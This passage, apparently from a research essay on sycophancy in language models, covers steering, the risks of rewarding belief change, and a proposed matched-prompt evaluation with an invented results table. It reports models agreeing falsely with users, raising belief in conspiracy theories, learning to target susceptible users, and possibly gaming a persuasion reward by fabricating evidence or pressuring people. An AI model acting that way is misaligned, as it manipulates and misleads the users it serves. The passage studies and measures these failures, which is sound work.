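Steering needs no retraining, and in the models tested in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, it could change false agreement while changing little else. It was less precise in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), which tested agreement with both sides of various questions. On established facts, the model almost never agreed with false statements even before steering, so there was little to improve. But its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. On matters of opinion, agreement fell by 92% with one side and 75% with the other. Steering had made the model less likely to agree in general, which a test that used only false beliefs would not have shown.

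Ogasawara and colleagues found that steering can also remove warmth, so it seems better suited to studying how the traits are connected than to controlling a deployed chatbot. Gupta and colleagues used a related technique to study models after consistency training. They reset a few components of each model to the values they had without the hint, which corrected most of the errors that hints still caused. This showed that the training had left the original mechanism in place. Resetting components this way requires a version of the prompt without the user's belief, which is easy to make for a multiple-choice question but hard for a long personal message.

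### Rewarding the AI for changing beliefs

To train an AI to use rapport to correct false beliefs, a developer might reward it when a conversation changes the user's beliefs. Training could then reinforce warmth if it helps. But this rewards persuasion, and it leads towards the truth only if the beliefs are checked against a source outside the conversation.

Suppose two users each have 80% confidence in a claim, and after talking to the AI each has 60%. The first user's claim was false, so the change is a correction. The second user's claim was true, so the AI has misled them. A reward based on the size of the change would give 20 points for both conversations. The developer needs a reward that depends on the truth:

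reward = distance from the truth before the conversation − distance after it

If a false claim has a true value of 0 and a true claim has one of 100, the first conversation earns 20 points and the second loses 20. If the AI decided which claims are false, its mistakes would earn the same reward as its corrections. That risk is real, because in Costello and colleagues' experiments GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. Many claims, such as theories about the origin of COVID-19, also have no agreed value.

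Even with reliable truth labels, an AI could earn the reward through bad methods, such as making up evidence for a true conclusion or pressing people until they reported a lower belief rating just to end the conversation. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Williams and others, who found that models trained on users' feedback learned to target the most susceptible users when the models could identify them. A reward for belief change might likewise teach an AI to find the people who are easiest to persuade and the emotional appeals that work on them.

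It seems safer to base the training reward on the reply itself and to use belief change to evaluate the finished model. Independent checkers can judge whether a reply is accurate, answers the question and treats the user with respect. Researchers can then run a randomised trial to measure whether people who talk to the model hold more accurate beliefs several weeks later.

### A matched-prompt test

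To tell these objectives apart, a developer could test each model on prompts that differ only in four features. The claim is either false or true, for example that antibiotics cure colds or that they don't. The user either asks whether the claim is true or says they think it is, and may or may not mention being worn out from looking after a sick child. The system prompt asks for either a warm or a plain manner. This gives 16 versions of each question, and the developer would need hundreds of questions.

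One set of judges would record only whether the verdict was correct, incorrect or missing, and another only whether the reply acknowledged the user's situation and treated them kindly. A single judgement of "validation" would not separate the two. Zhang and colleagues found that a common measure of validation counted most warm replies as validating, even when they told the poster what they had done wrong, so it didn't rise in models that had become much readier to endorse people. The tone judges should also compare replies with the same verdict, since people tend to feel better understood by an AI that agrees with them.

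The invented results below show why the test needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

| Invented model | Affirms true beliefs | Affirms false beliefs | Acknowledges distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Trained on approval | 97% | 35% | 95% |
| Trained to resist users | 70% | 5% | 30% |
| Trained on accuracy, then warmth | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The last two models would score equally on a test with only false beliefs, and the model trained on approval would score as high as the best one on a test of empathy alone.

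The first two columns also show whether a model has become worse at telling true from false or just readier to agree. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these by converting each percentage into a z-score, its position on a normal curve:

discrimination = z(share of right users affirmed) − z(share of wrong users affirmed)

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the original model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were, which gives a discrimination of about 0.69. If those rates rose to 75% and 49%, discrimination would be 0.70. The model would still distinguish the two groups as well as before, but it would endorse 15 more of every 100 people who were in the wrong. The researchers found this pattern in their trained models, which suggests that a developer would need to change how the model uses its knowledge, and that teaching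 it more facts would help little.

Parts of this test already exist. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) compares the same question with and without a stated belief. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same claim to the user, a neutral third party or an expert, which can show whether a model defers to the user in particular or to anyone who offers an answer. In SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 prompts, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label how well founded each user's claim is and give every model the same messages. Ibrahim and colleagues combine emotions with false beliefs in their prompts.

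Testing with a single message would still miss models that give in later, so each conversation should continue for several turns. In some conversations, the user would repeat the claim more insistently, and in others they would offer real evidence. A good model would stay kind in both cases but change its verdict only in response to the evidence.

The test should also include what a chatbot knows about a returning user, since rapport often builds over many conversations. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so conversation length was not the cause.

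Finally, some messages should resemble the ones people actually write. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that tests which insert an explicit belief may overlook sycophancy in personal conversations, where the model has no neutral version of the message to answer first. For example, a mother who believes vaccines cause autism may write only that she should never have let them give her son that injection. A kind reply could accept the false belief behind her guilt without mentioning vaccines.
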